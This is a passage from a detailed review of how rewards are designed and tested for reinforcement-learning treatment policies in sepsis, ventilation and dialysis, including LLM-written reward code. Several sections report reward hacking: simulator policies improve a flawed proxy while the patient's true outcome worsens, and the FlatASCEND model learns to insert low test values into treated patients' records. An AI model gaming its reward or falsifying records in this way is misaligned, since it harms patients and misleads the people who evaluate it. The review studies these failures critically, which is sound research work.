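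Yu and colleagues' program learned only the seven weights in its reward. They took the reward's components from the hospital guidelines that Prasad and colleagues had used, including a heart rate of at most 130 and a breathing rate of at most 30. DIRL-MT, Yu and Huang's sepsis method, also learned weights for markers that people had chosen.

The learned weights differed a lot from equal ones, but the resulting policy hardly did:

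| | Inferred weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on staying within normal ranges | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Weight on sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Weight on remaining on the ventilator | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Agreement with clinicians on both decisions | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Agreement on propofol level alone | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that clinicians care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. A gain of 0.4 percentage points in agreement, measured on 141 test admissions, is very weak evidence for that. If two such different sets of weights predict clinicians' behavior almost equally well, we can't tell from that behavior which set the clinicians had in mind.

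The largest weight is on the term for remaining on the ventilator. Yu and colleagues describe this term as a penalty, but their printed formula adds points for it, and they allowed only positive weights, so the weight could not reverse the sign. If the program used that formula, its result implies that clinicians wanted to keep patients on the ventilator.

The method also depends on clinicians' decisions being close to the best possible. Occasional mistakes do little harm because they look like random choices, but a habit that most clinicians share looks like a goal. If they routinely give too much fluid, as Komorowski and colleagues suspect junior doctors do, the inferred reward will favor giving a lot of fluid. Decisions also reflect circumstances that should not become goals. Yu and colleagues abandoned a simpler inverse method because it failed to converge, and they blamed features such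 as length of stay, which depended partly on bed shortages and doctors' personal preferences.

Yu and colleagues' results give a reason to worry, because the policy most closely resembled the care they considered least expert. They divided the test patients into a group whose ventilation went well, which they called expert data, and groups with failed breathing trials or repeated intubations. The policy agreed with clinicians' propofol choices in 44.5% of steps in the expert group, but in 63.4% for patients who needed the breathing tube more than once. The reason may simply be that sedation was more predictable in these patients, since the equal-weight policy showed the same pattern.

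If the assumption holds, clinicians' decisions are already the best possible under the inferred reward, so a program trained on that reward could only reproduce them. It might still make care more consistent or help less experienced doctors. To improve on the best clinicians, it would need other evidence about what helps patients.

### Rewards written by a language model

Language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so they can supply clinical knowledge that isn't in the hospital's records. *medR* uses this knowledge to write a reward function as computer code.

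The method starts by choosing what to measure. A language model receives a summary of every available measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and with treatment. The model picks the seven most useful measurements and justifies each choice. The researchers repeat the request and keep measurements that appear in at least 60% of the answers, and then clinicians check the list. For sepsis, the final choices were SOFA, base excess (a measure of acid balance), lactate, urine output, mean arterial pressure and heart rate.

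The model's instructions were to exclude direct proxies for treatment, to prevent reward hacking. It still selected SOFA, although giving norepinephrine raises the score, and mean arterial pressure, which vasopressors raise directly. Both remained after the vote and the clinicians' check.

The model then writes 20 candidate reward functions, each of which takes the change in potential and subtracts a penalty for treatment. In the published sepsis example, the blood-pressure part of the potential is a bell curve that peaks at 75 mm Hg. On this curve, the woman with pneumonia would score 0.57 at her initial pressure of 56 and 0.86 at 65. A measurement's weight falls to 37% of its original value after six hours.

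*medR* chooses among the 20 candidates by comparing each reward's totals with past patients' records in three tests. The survival test checks whether the totals correlate with survival and a stable SOFA score. The confidence test favors rewards that are higher when measurements are recent, and the competence test favors rewards that are higher when patients improve on low doses. A search algorithm finds the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three tests, and the researchers choose the one with the best overall balance.

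These tests contain clinical judgments too. As printed, the survival test gives credit for each hour in which SOFA is within two points of its starting value. A patient whose score falls from 9 to 3 therefore loses credit, as does one whose score rises from 9 to 15. The accompanying text mentions only increases, so this may be a misprint.

The printed code has more serious problems. In the example for dialysis dosing, a comment correctly gives the normal range of potassium as about 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L. But the code works with values rescaled so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, and it sets the target in the wrong place. With the range given in the code, the target works out at 5.2 mmol/L:

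| Potassium (mmol/L) | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| 4.2 (normal) | 0.07 |
| 5.2 (slightly high) | 1.00 |
| 6.0 (dangerously high) | 0.25 |

This score rates a patient with dangerously high potassium as better off than one with a normal level. The target for creatinine has the same kind of error. All three printed examples also use quantities that the code never defines. None would run as printed, so the versions used in training must have been different, and we can't tell whether those versions had the wrong targets. *medR* reports that clinicians checked the choice of measurements, but doesn't mention a clinical check of the code. An intensive-care doctor would immediately reject a potassium target of 5.2, but might not recognise it written as 0.42 in the code.

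### Did the generated rewards work better?

*medR* compared its method with two simpler uses of language models. In one, a model wrote the reward code in a single attempt, without instructions about the reward's components. In the other, a model was given each patient's whole record, including whether the patient survived, and assigned points to the steps it identified as crucial. The points had to total +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. The table shows each policy's estimated value with a 95% confidence interval. Values closer to zero are better.

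| Reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *medR*, GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |
| *medR*, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.4 (−13.2 to −11.6) | −18.4 (−20.1 to −16.7) | −39.5 (−52.4 to −26.6) |
| Single-attempt code, GPT-5 | −28.7 (−31.1 to −25.8) | −22.0 (−24.7 to −19.3) | −39.9 (−53.4 to −26.4) |
| Single-attempt code, Qwen3-Max | −15.2 (−15.8 to −14.5) | −24.1 (−27.0 to −22.0) | −41.2 (−53.8 to −28.0) |
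| Points assigned directly, GPT-OSS-20B | −17.9 (−18.9 to −17.1) | −20.7 (−22.9 to −18.8) | −39.0 (−52.6 to −25.3) |

*medR* improved most clearly on hand-made rewards in ventilation, where the best hand-made reward scored −24.3. In sepsis, the best hand-made reward scored −13.1, with a confidence interval that overlaps *medR*'s. In dialysis dosing, the intervals are too wide to separate any of the methods. All these values depend on a scoring reward that another language model wrote, so they may favor rewards that resemble what a language model would write.

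The structure of *medR*'s framework seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4 when both used the framework, and in sepsis it did much better than GPT-5 writing code in a single attempt.

*medR* concludes that language models are unsuited to assigning points directly, because they can recognise abnormal measurements but can't work out which decisions caused the outcome. The paper attributes this to hindsight. A model that is told the patient died and must assign −15 points will penalise some decision even if every decision was reasonable.

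That explanation is plausible, but the results support it less strongly than *medR* suggests. Its main example is dialysis dosing, where direct scoring led to 50.6% agreement with clinicians on doses for survivors, compared with 66.4% for *medR*. But direct scoring used GPT-OSS-20B, while *medR* used GPT-4. When *medR* also used GPT-OSS-20B, agreement was 53.8%, and the results varied by more than ten points between training runs. Direct scoring also had a better estimated value in ventilation than any hand-made reward. The experiment provides little evidence of how well direct scoring would work with a more capable model.

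### Learning from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a summary of what happened. Tan and colleagues used these summaries to learn a reward for sepsis, in a method called Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR). A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and gave the hospital stay a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a sudden deterioration that treatment might have prevented |
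| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting problems or near the end of life |
| 4 | Survived with a partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with a good recovery |

These scores apply to whole stays, so Tan and colleagues needed a way to turn them into rewards for single steps. They trained a network to give a reward for each four-hour step from the patient's measurements and treatment. The rewards for a stay add up to a total R, and the network learns from pairs of patients. The probability that patient i had the better course than patient j is

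exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

This gives 50% if the two totals are equal and 88% if the first is two points higher. Training changes the rewards so that patients with higher scores tend to have higher totals. As with InferNet, the rewards for individual steps have to be learned from information about the whole stay, but here the totals only have to rank patients correctly.

The language model also rates from 0 to 1 how much each summary reveals about sepsis treatment. A pair's weight is the difference between the two scores multiplied by both ratings, which limits the influence of a stay that was mostly about, for example, a heart attack. Two patients with scores of 5 and 2 and ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 get a weight of 2.16, while scores of 4 and 3 and ratings of 0.6 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.30.

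Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The language model's scores matched the clinicians' scores (0.910) about as closely as the clinicians' scores matched one another (0.917).

Part of that agreement was easy to achieve, because the summary includes whether the patient died, which separates scores of 1 and 2 from the rest. The language model and a clinician gave exactly the same score 72% of the time, compared with 74% for two clinicians. Kappa was only 0.66 between the model and clinicians, and 0.68 between clinicians, for ratings of how much a summary revealed about sepsis treatment. High agreement can't show that the scale is right, since everyone used the same one.

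To check that the summaries contributed information, Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and retrained the reward. The resulting reward was almost unrelated to patients' outcomes. With the correct scores, a patient's total reward correlated more strongly than a survival-only reward with days alive without organ support (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less strongly with death (−0.57 compared with −0.64).

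### Better recovery at similar mortality

Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on the learned reward and tested whether patients did worse when their treatment differed from what the policy recommended. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with each standard deviation increase in disagreement in MIMIC-IV, with 95% confidence intervals. A larger change toward worse outcomes counts in the policy's favor.

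| Outcome | Policy from discharge summaries | Survival-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death in hospital | +0.48 (0.40 to 0.55) | +0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) |
| Days alive without organ support in the first week | −0.84 (−0.90 to −0.79) | −0.62 (−0.68 to −0.56) |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 (7.1 to 8.5) | +5.1 (4.4 to 5.9) |
| Discharge score, from 0 (death or hospice) to 7 (home) | −0.47 (−0.53 to −0.41) | −0.33 (−0.39 to −0.27) |

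The two policies were similarly associated with mortality, but the one from discharge summaries was more strongly associated with recovery. In the Amsterdam patients, the two policies differed less on recovery, and their confidence intervals overlapped. For days without organ support, for example, the figures were −0.59 and −0.52.

The definitions of these outcomes may explain some of the advantage. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient receives no vasopressor, and any patient on a vasopressor counts as in shock. A policy that recommends little vasopressor will disagree most with clinicians who give a lot, and their patients have fewer support-free days and longer shock by definition. The learned policy seems to recommend less treatment. Each standard deviation of disagreement with it was associated with 61 mL more fluid per four-hour step, compared with 18 mL for the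 survival-only policy. The difference in vasopressor doses was smaller but in the same direction.

The discharge score has a related weakness. The language model's input included where patients went after hospital, and its prompt described going home as a sign of good recovery. A reward learned from its scores should therefore correlate with discharge home, whether or not the policy's treatments help patients get there.

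### Does hindsight matter?

Discharge summaries may be biased because whoever writes them already knows how the stay ended, and this can change their view of how good the treatment was. Using the outcome isn't a mistake in itself, since a survival reward also uses information from the end of the stay.

CN-PR is less exposed to this than the direct scoring that *medR* tested. Its language model rates the whole stay and never attributes the outcome to a particular dose. The reward network receives only the patient's condition and treatment at each step, so its input doesn't include whether the patient later died.

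But hindsight can still affect the scores. The difference between a score of 1 and a score of 2 depends on whether a death seems preventable or inevitable, and a doctor who knows that treatment failed may describe the illness as irreversible from the start. Doctors may also be reluctant to write that their own decisions contributed to a death, and the language model has only their account to work from.

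Ranking a 2 above a 1 is questionable for another reason. The instructions reserve 2 partly for patients who were already in very poor health, such as those with metastatic cancer, so the score reflects the patient's prior health as well as how treatment went. The ranking also places a long decline on life support above a sudden death, an order some patients and families would reverse.

Summaries describe the whole hospital stay, while the reward covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis of sepsis. If a patient recovers from sepsis and has a stroke two weeks later, her low score counts against her early fluids and vasopressors unless the relevance rating is low enough. Tan and colleagues suggest using notes written during the stay, which would help with both the mismatch in timing and hindsight bias. Researchers could also ask clinicians who don't know the outcome to judge the first three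 days, then compare their scores with those based on the full summary.

### What clinicians still have to supply

None of these methods works without clinical expertise, but they need it in different places:

| Method | What people no longer write by hand | What the method still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | Normal ranges and weights | The choice of outcome and inputs, and a check that treatment can't lower the predicted risk misleadingly |
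| RUDDER and InferNet | Normal ranges, weights and delays | A definition of the outcome, and enough records to divide it correctly |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Weights | Good past decisions and, for Yu and colleagues, hand-written components |
| *medR* | Reward code, including ranges and weights | Instructions, a clinical check of the measurements, and three selection tests |
| CN-PR | Ranges and weights | Detailed scoring instructions, doctors' summaries and a clinical check of the scores |

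RUDDER and InferNet come closest to removing the need for expertise, but they rely more heavily on data. A network that learns only from survival in the same records lacks the outside knowledge built into a hand-made reward, such as the belief that falling lactate is a good sign. It may use the records more efficiently, but it can't make up for missing evidence, and it is subject to the same confounding.

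Language models bring in outside knowledge, which makes them more promising for small datasets. But people still need clinical expertise to write the instructions and the checks. Under CN-PR's instructions, for instance, new dialysis that continues at discharge should usually mean a score of 3, while dialysis that began before the illness should not lower the score. These are still hand-written clinical rules, but they are in English, so a doctor can read and criticise them more easily than a set of numerical weights.

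The reward that CN-PR learns from those rules is harder to inspect because it is a neural network. Tan and colleagues therefore plotted its average reward for all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses at three levels of illness. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, it penalised higher doses of both. For patients with scores above 15, it rewarded moderate doses more than minimal treatment. A clinician can judge whether that pattern makes sense without understanding the network. The same kind of plot for *medR*'s potassium score would have made the wrong target obvious.

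## How can the reward make a policy safer or more dangerous?

A reward can lead a policy to harm patients in at least four ways. The policy can improve a marker without helping the patient, over-treat because the reward does not penalize treatment, hold a patient stable to keep collecting reward, or change doses abruptly because the reward does not account for such changes. Researchers have found abrupt dose changes in the recommendations of a trained sepsis policy. They have also seen trained policies improve the wrong marker in simulated patients, and recommend higher doses when the reward did not penalize treatment, although nobody has shown that the extra treatment did harm. So far, researchers have only argued that a policy could hold patients stable to collect reward.

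### Two trials in which the marker improved and more patients died

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats from the ventricles are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* explains that patients first took the drugs openly, to identify those whose abnormal rhythms fell by 80 to 90%. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a drug (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo.

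Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, which is linked to death. The NICE-SUGAR trial tested tighter glucose control. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports on 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals. Staff used insulin to aim for 81 to 108 mg/dL in half of the patients and 180 mg/dL or less in the others. The CAST deaths in the table come from Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

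| | CAST | NICE-SUGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | Extra ventricular beats | Blood glucose |
| Effect of treatment on the marker | 80 to 90% suppression before randomization | Average of 115 mg/dL, against 144 |
| Follow-up | 10 months on average | 90 days |
| Deaths with treatment aimed at the marker | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) |
| Deaths in the comparison group | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

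In CAST, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, and patients with fewer extra beats tended to live longer. Yet the drugs more than doubled the death rate, and 43 patients taking them died of arrhythmia, against 16 on placebo. A program rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have rated these drugs highly.

In NICE-SUGAR, the harm may have come partly from lowering glucose too far. Severe hypoglycemia, a glucose level of 40 mg/dL or less, occurred in 6.8% of the intensively treated patients and 0.5% of the others. Applied to glucose, the formula used for heparin rewards would score a level of 70, slightly below the target, almost the same as a dangerous level of 35.

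Later evidence shows the lack of benefit more clearly than the extra deaths. *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual patients' data from randomized trials and found no reduction in mortality, more cases of severe hypoglycemia, and no subgroup that benefited.

### Improving the wrong number in a simulator

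A policy that earns a high reward but fails the true aim is easiest to catch in a simulator, where researchers know both the reward and the aim. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four settings, including a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. More capable policies often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse on the true aim. In the diabetes version described by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the flawed reward favored lower spending on insulin and hospital visits. The resulting policy cut costs but did not minimize the patient's health risk.

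No intensive-care researcher would choose that reward, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a plausible marker such as lactate would fail. *FlatASCEND* (2026) used more realistic markers, but in a model that generates artificial patient records instead of choosing treatments. The researchers rewarded it for records in which drugs had the expected effects on blood tests. It learned to insert low test values into the records of treated patients, and it lost all three correct drug associations it had before this training. The researchers attribute the failure to circularity, because the reward and the evaluation used the same markers. Treatment studies risk the same circularity, even though a treatment policy can't write its own blood results.

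The closest evidence from hospital data comes from the pain-only sedation policy. Mortality was higher among patients whose treatment more closely matched the policy, but differences in how ill the patients were could explain this.

### Costless treatment and long stays

A policy may over-treat patients when the reward includes a drug's benefits but not its harms. If the reward includes survival, a fatal overdose counts against the policy, but a non-fatal injury from the drug does not. If the reward covers only blood pressure, neither counts. Policies trained without *medR*'s penalty for treatment tended to give higher doses, but higher doses aren't necessarily worse.

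The incentive to hold a patient stable comes from rewarding time spent in a good state. Suppose a program earns +1 for every hour in which blood pressure is in range, +100 for survival and −100 for death. Without discounting, two extra days in range earn 48 points, the same as the expected gain from raising the chance of survival by 24 percentage points. A reward for changes in a score avoids this incentive because a steady score earns nothing.

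*medR* argues that combined rewards make policies "loiter" in this way. Its evidence is that such rewards scored well on its survival test and badly on its test of efficient treatment, but neither test involves a trained policy. A direct test would check whether a trained policy keeps simulated patients in intensive care when they could leave.

### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for abrupt dose changes recommended by a policy trained with an adapted version of the 2017 SOFA and lactate reward. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so stopping a high dose suddenly can make blood pressure collapse. Starting a high dose suddenly can push blood pressure too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians therefore usually change the dose gradually, but the reward did not favor gradual changes.

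The researchers counted patients whose dose jumped, from one four-hour step to the next, between zero and the highest of the five levels, a change of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They then trained a modified policy, including the latest change in dose in the patient's state and adding a penalty for these jumps to the error that training minimizes.

| In 2,160 test patients | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
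|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one such jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of decisions that included a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy made far fewer jumps, but its jumps still affected three times as many patients as clinicians' jumps did. Its estimated advantage over clinicians was also about three-quarters smaller than the learned policy's. Avoiding jumps may have made the policy less effective, or much of the original advantage may have come from unreliable estimates for doses that clinicians rarely gave.

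The penalty applies only to changes larger than 0.75, so it misses some that are nearly as abrupt. A jump from the lowest nonzero level (0.04) to the highest (0.786) is a change of 0.746. The reward would not penalize this jump, and the table would not count it.

It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the improvement. In the printed formula, the penalty depends only on which treatment has the highest estimated value. A tiny adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which treatment that is, so the penalty would rarely affect how training adjusts the network. The code may differ from the formula, or most of the improvement may have come from the new information about dose changes. Jia and colleagues did not test the two modifications separately.

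The policy never treated these patients. It made each recommendation for a condition that the clinicians' doses had produced, so the number of jumps could differ if staff followed the policy from the start.

### A survival-only reward is not safe by default

A policy rewarded only for survival can still recommend dangerous treatment. *Trajectory Inspection* rebuilt the AI Clinician from 20,090 admissions, using its original survival-only reward, and compared simulated courses with patients' medical records.

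One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and later gave her diuretics to remove excess fluid. For patients in her state, the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Following this recommendation would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs.

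The recommendation depended on very few patients. Clinicians had given that treatment in that state only six times, and all six patients survived. With the most common treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. The program therefore rated the rare treatment more highly. But if the true survival rate were 92% with either treatment, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

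Other cases were similar. The researchers examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely given the treatment the policy recommended, about six times per state on average. In 99 of them, clinicians' most common treatment included no vasopressor, yet the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, and a large dose in 49. These states accounted for 26% of the recorded steps used in training.

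The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, which clinicians would normally not allow. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end of 4.9% of recorded stays and 52.8% of simulated ones.

The way the researchers placed the final reward contributed to this. Records stopped after 20 steps, and patients still in intensive care then received their 90-day outcome immediately, as if their stay had ended. The model could not represent that this happened only at step 20, so it learned that even a very sick patient had some chance of being discharged at any moment. The four-hour steps made the problem worse, because the action recorded the highest dose in each step, even if staff had stopped the drug well before the patient left.

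A second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after his care changed to comfort measures. In all five simulated courses, he survived 90 days on a restrictive regime of fluids and vasopressors. Neither treatment could have removed the tumor, and the model had too little information about the tumor to account for this.

### Penalties for unsafe recommendations

The AI Clinician had no fixed rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions (University of York, *Rewards and reprimands*, 2022). Festor, Jia and colleagues tried to add this protection through the reward (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, 2022). Clinicians helped define four unsafe scenarios, two of which use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

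| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points | Clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid level (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 37% |

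The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than clinicians in three scenarios. In a fourth, where a patient with low pressures received no fluid, there was no significant difference. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for every unsafe decision in the training data. They had found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was enough to change the policy's recommendations.

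| | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy. That is a small improvement for such a large penalty. If survival and death still counted for +100 and −100, the 30-point penalty was equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. If the retrained policy also made one recommendation for each of 750 groups of patients, it could not single out the few in a group whose blood pressure was dangerously low. A rule that checked each patient's actual blood pressure could block all of these unsafe decisions.

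Some of the decisions labeled unsafe may also have been reasonable. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with lower SOFA scores and lower lactate, who may have been well enough to tolerate it. They may have deliberately kept blood pressure high in patients with certain kinds of brain hemorrhage. The data probably also included some dying patients for whom staff had chosen not to treat low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients fared worse after these decisions.

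They conclude that the penalties improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, so a value of 0 would mean that half the clinicians' patients died, but 90-day mortality in the original AI Clinician study was about 19%. Because the estimate for clinicians is so far off, the evaluation can't show that the penalties left performance largely intact.

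### How much did DeepVent owe to its reward?

Conservative Q-learning is meant to make a policy safer without changing the reward, by lowering the estimated value of treatments that have little support in the data. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) combined it with an intermediate reward in a system called DeepVent. Every four hours, DeepVent chose the size of each breath, the oxygen concentration and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. Its terminal reward was +1 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −1 if the patient had died.

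The intermediate reward was the change in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient's vital signs and blood tests are from normal. The researchers removed oxygen concentration and breathing rate from the score so that the program couldn't earn reward just by setting them to normal values. The printed formula gives a positive reward when the score rises, which is probably a misprint, because a higher score means a sicker patient.

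They evaluated every policy on survival alone, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on the intermediate reward:

| Policy | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 |
| Program that imitates physicians | 0.572 |
| DeepVent without the intermediate reward | 0.729 |
| DeepVent with the intermediate reward | 0.743 |

The intermediate reward accounts for 0.014 of the 0.241 gain over physicians, or about 6%. The rest came without it.

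The evidence also suggests that the algorithm, more than the intermediate reward, made DeepVent safer. DeepVent mostly chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, which is within the recommended range. A standard double deep Q-network, which lacked the conservative step, often chose more than 15 mL per kilogram, a volume associated with lung injury and death. It also predicted returns above 1, the highest possible, and its overestimates were worse for unusual patients, while DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1. Kondrup and colleagues did not show which settings DeepVent chose without the intermediate reward, so the reward may still have made a small contribution to safety.

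The intermediate reward had a surprisingly small effect, given the discount factor. Training used a factor of 0.75 per step, so at the first decision, survival at the end of a 72-hour record counted for less than 0.01, while a change equal to a tenth of the APACHE range counted for 0.1. The intermediate reward should therefore have dominated early decisions. The physicians' value of 0.502 would be impossible with this discounting over 72 hours, so the evaluation must have used a different factor. That makes it harder to judge the training reward from the estimates.

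Later ventilation studies keep similar rewards and add further safeguards outside the reward. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024) reuses DeepVent's reward but also estimates the uncertainty in the program's choices. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds driving pressure, the pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath, to the intermediate reward and uses a conservative method that accounts for uncertainty.

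### Constraints instead of penalties

A penalty lets the program trade safety against other goals. A constraint sets a limit that the policy has to meet:

maximize the expected total reward, subject to expected total safety cost ≤ limit

The designer can penalize violations by choosing how much each one counts against the reward, but this sets no limit on how many occur. A constraint lets the designer set that limit, and the training procedure then adjusts how much each violation counts.

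In insulin dosing, a separate limit on low glucose can make a policy safer. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) used a main reward that penalized both high and low glucose, and a second measure that penalized only low glucose. A program can then look for better overall control while using the second measure to guard against an increase in hypoglycemia like the one tight control caused in the NICE-SUGAR trial.

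*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) applies constraints to sepsis treatment and argues that a SOFA reward encourages movement toward normal measurements but can't guarantee that every state along the way is safe. Two studies from 2026 also keep safety separate from a smooth SOFA-based reward. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) constrains lactate and measures how often the policy increases treatment when a patient deteriorates. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes the MedGym simulator, counts up to three safety violations at each decision, with lactate as the main criterion.

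Lactate is still a surrogate marker when it is moved from the reward to a constraint. Patients can also violate the constraint before receiving any treatment. The 60-year-old woman with pneumonia would violate a limit of 4 mmol/L on arrival, because her lactate is already 4.2. Because the constraint applies to the expected total, a limit of one violation per patient would allow ten violations in one patient if nine others had none.

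Limits on doses are easier to enforce, because software can block a dose before anyone gives it. But the software can apply a limit reliably only if the policy specifies the dose precisely enough. The highest vasopressor level in Jia and colleagues' study covered doses from 0.45 to 1.005, so software enforcing a limit of 0.65 could not determine whether to block a recommendation of that level. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *IntelliLung* that dividing ventilator settings into levels can compromise safety, and they adapt two offline methods to choose exact values for continuous settings.

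### Finding treatments to avoid

Reinforcement learning can also improve safety by identifying states to avoid, which is an easier problem than finding the best treatment. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for *dead ends*, states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method needs no lactate weights or normal ranges because it learns only from whether patients died or left intensive care alive.

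It trains two networks without discounting. One receives −1 for death and zero otherwise, and the other receives +1 for recovery and zero otherwise. If the first network's values were exact, a value of −0.8 for a treatment would mean that at least 80% of patients who received it would die, even with the best possible care afterwards. The safety rule is

probability of choosing treatment a ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

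where Q_D is the value from the death network. A policy could therefore choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. In a true dead end every treatment has a value of −1, so the rule can't pick out a better one. Its use is in the states just before, where some treatments lead to a dead end and others don't.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, 1,881 of whom died. They raised a red flag when the death network's value fell to −0.25 and the recovery network's to 0.75. These thresholds are far from the −1 and 0 that define a dead end, so a flag indicates high risk rather than certain death.

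Twenty-four hours before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours, it identified 2.7% of non-survivors as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because survivors greatly outnumbered non-survivors, the method would flag about eight patients who died and five who lived if the 48-hour rates applied to all 2,942 test patients.

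The networks can also wrongly classify a patient's condition as untreatable when similar patients died after staff stopped treatment. In one case the researchers examined, the notes mention a discussion of moving to comfort measures only. If staff withdrew treatment from most patients in a certain state, nearly all of them would die, and the records couldn't show whether continued treatment would have saved some. Confounding by severity also remains a problem.

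Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method alone to deny anyone treatment. They intend its flags to bring a clinician to the bedside sooner. A false alarm then takes up some staff time, while the same error in a policy that chose doses could deprive a patient of needed treatment.

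## How can a reward be tested without experimenting on patients?

Clinicians can judge whether a reward makes sense and review the treatments it leads to, as in trajectory inspection. Researchers also want to measure how well patients would do under a policy. They usually use past records to estimate the policy's value, which is in units of some reward. The test is circular if the policy was trained on that same reward. Training searches for the policy that scores highest on it, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked.

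Suppose policy A would keep 88% of patients alive and lower their SOFA scores by 2 points on average, while policy B would keep 86% alive and lower the scores by 4 points. The table shows both policies' scores under four rewards, without discounting.

| Scoring reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | **76** | 72 |
| 1 for each point SOFA falls | 2 | **4** |
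| +15 or −15 for the outcome, 0.125 for each SOFA point | **11.65** | 11.30 |
| +15 or −15 for the outcome, 1 for each SOFA point | 13.4 | **14.8** |

With +15 for survival and −15 for death, the ranking of A and B reverses once a SOFA point is worth more than 0.3. A team that trained A on survival and a team that trained B on SOFA could each truthfully report that their own policy was better. Comparing A's 76 with B's 4 would be meaningless, because doubling the survival reward would turn 76 into 152 without changing any dose. Tan and colleagues call such comparisons "ill-posed", so they compared policies using patients' outcomes instead. *medR* scored every policy with one separate reward, which puts the values in the same units, but the ranking then depends on which reward the researchers pick.

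### Weighted importance sampling

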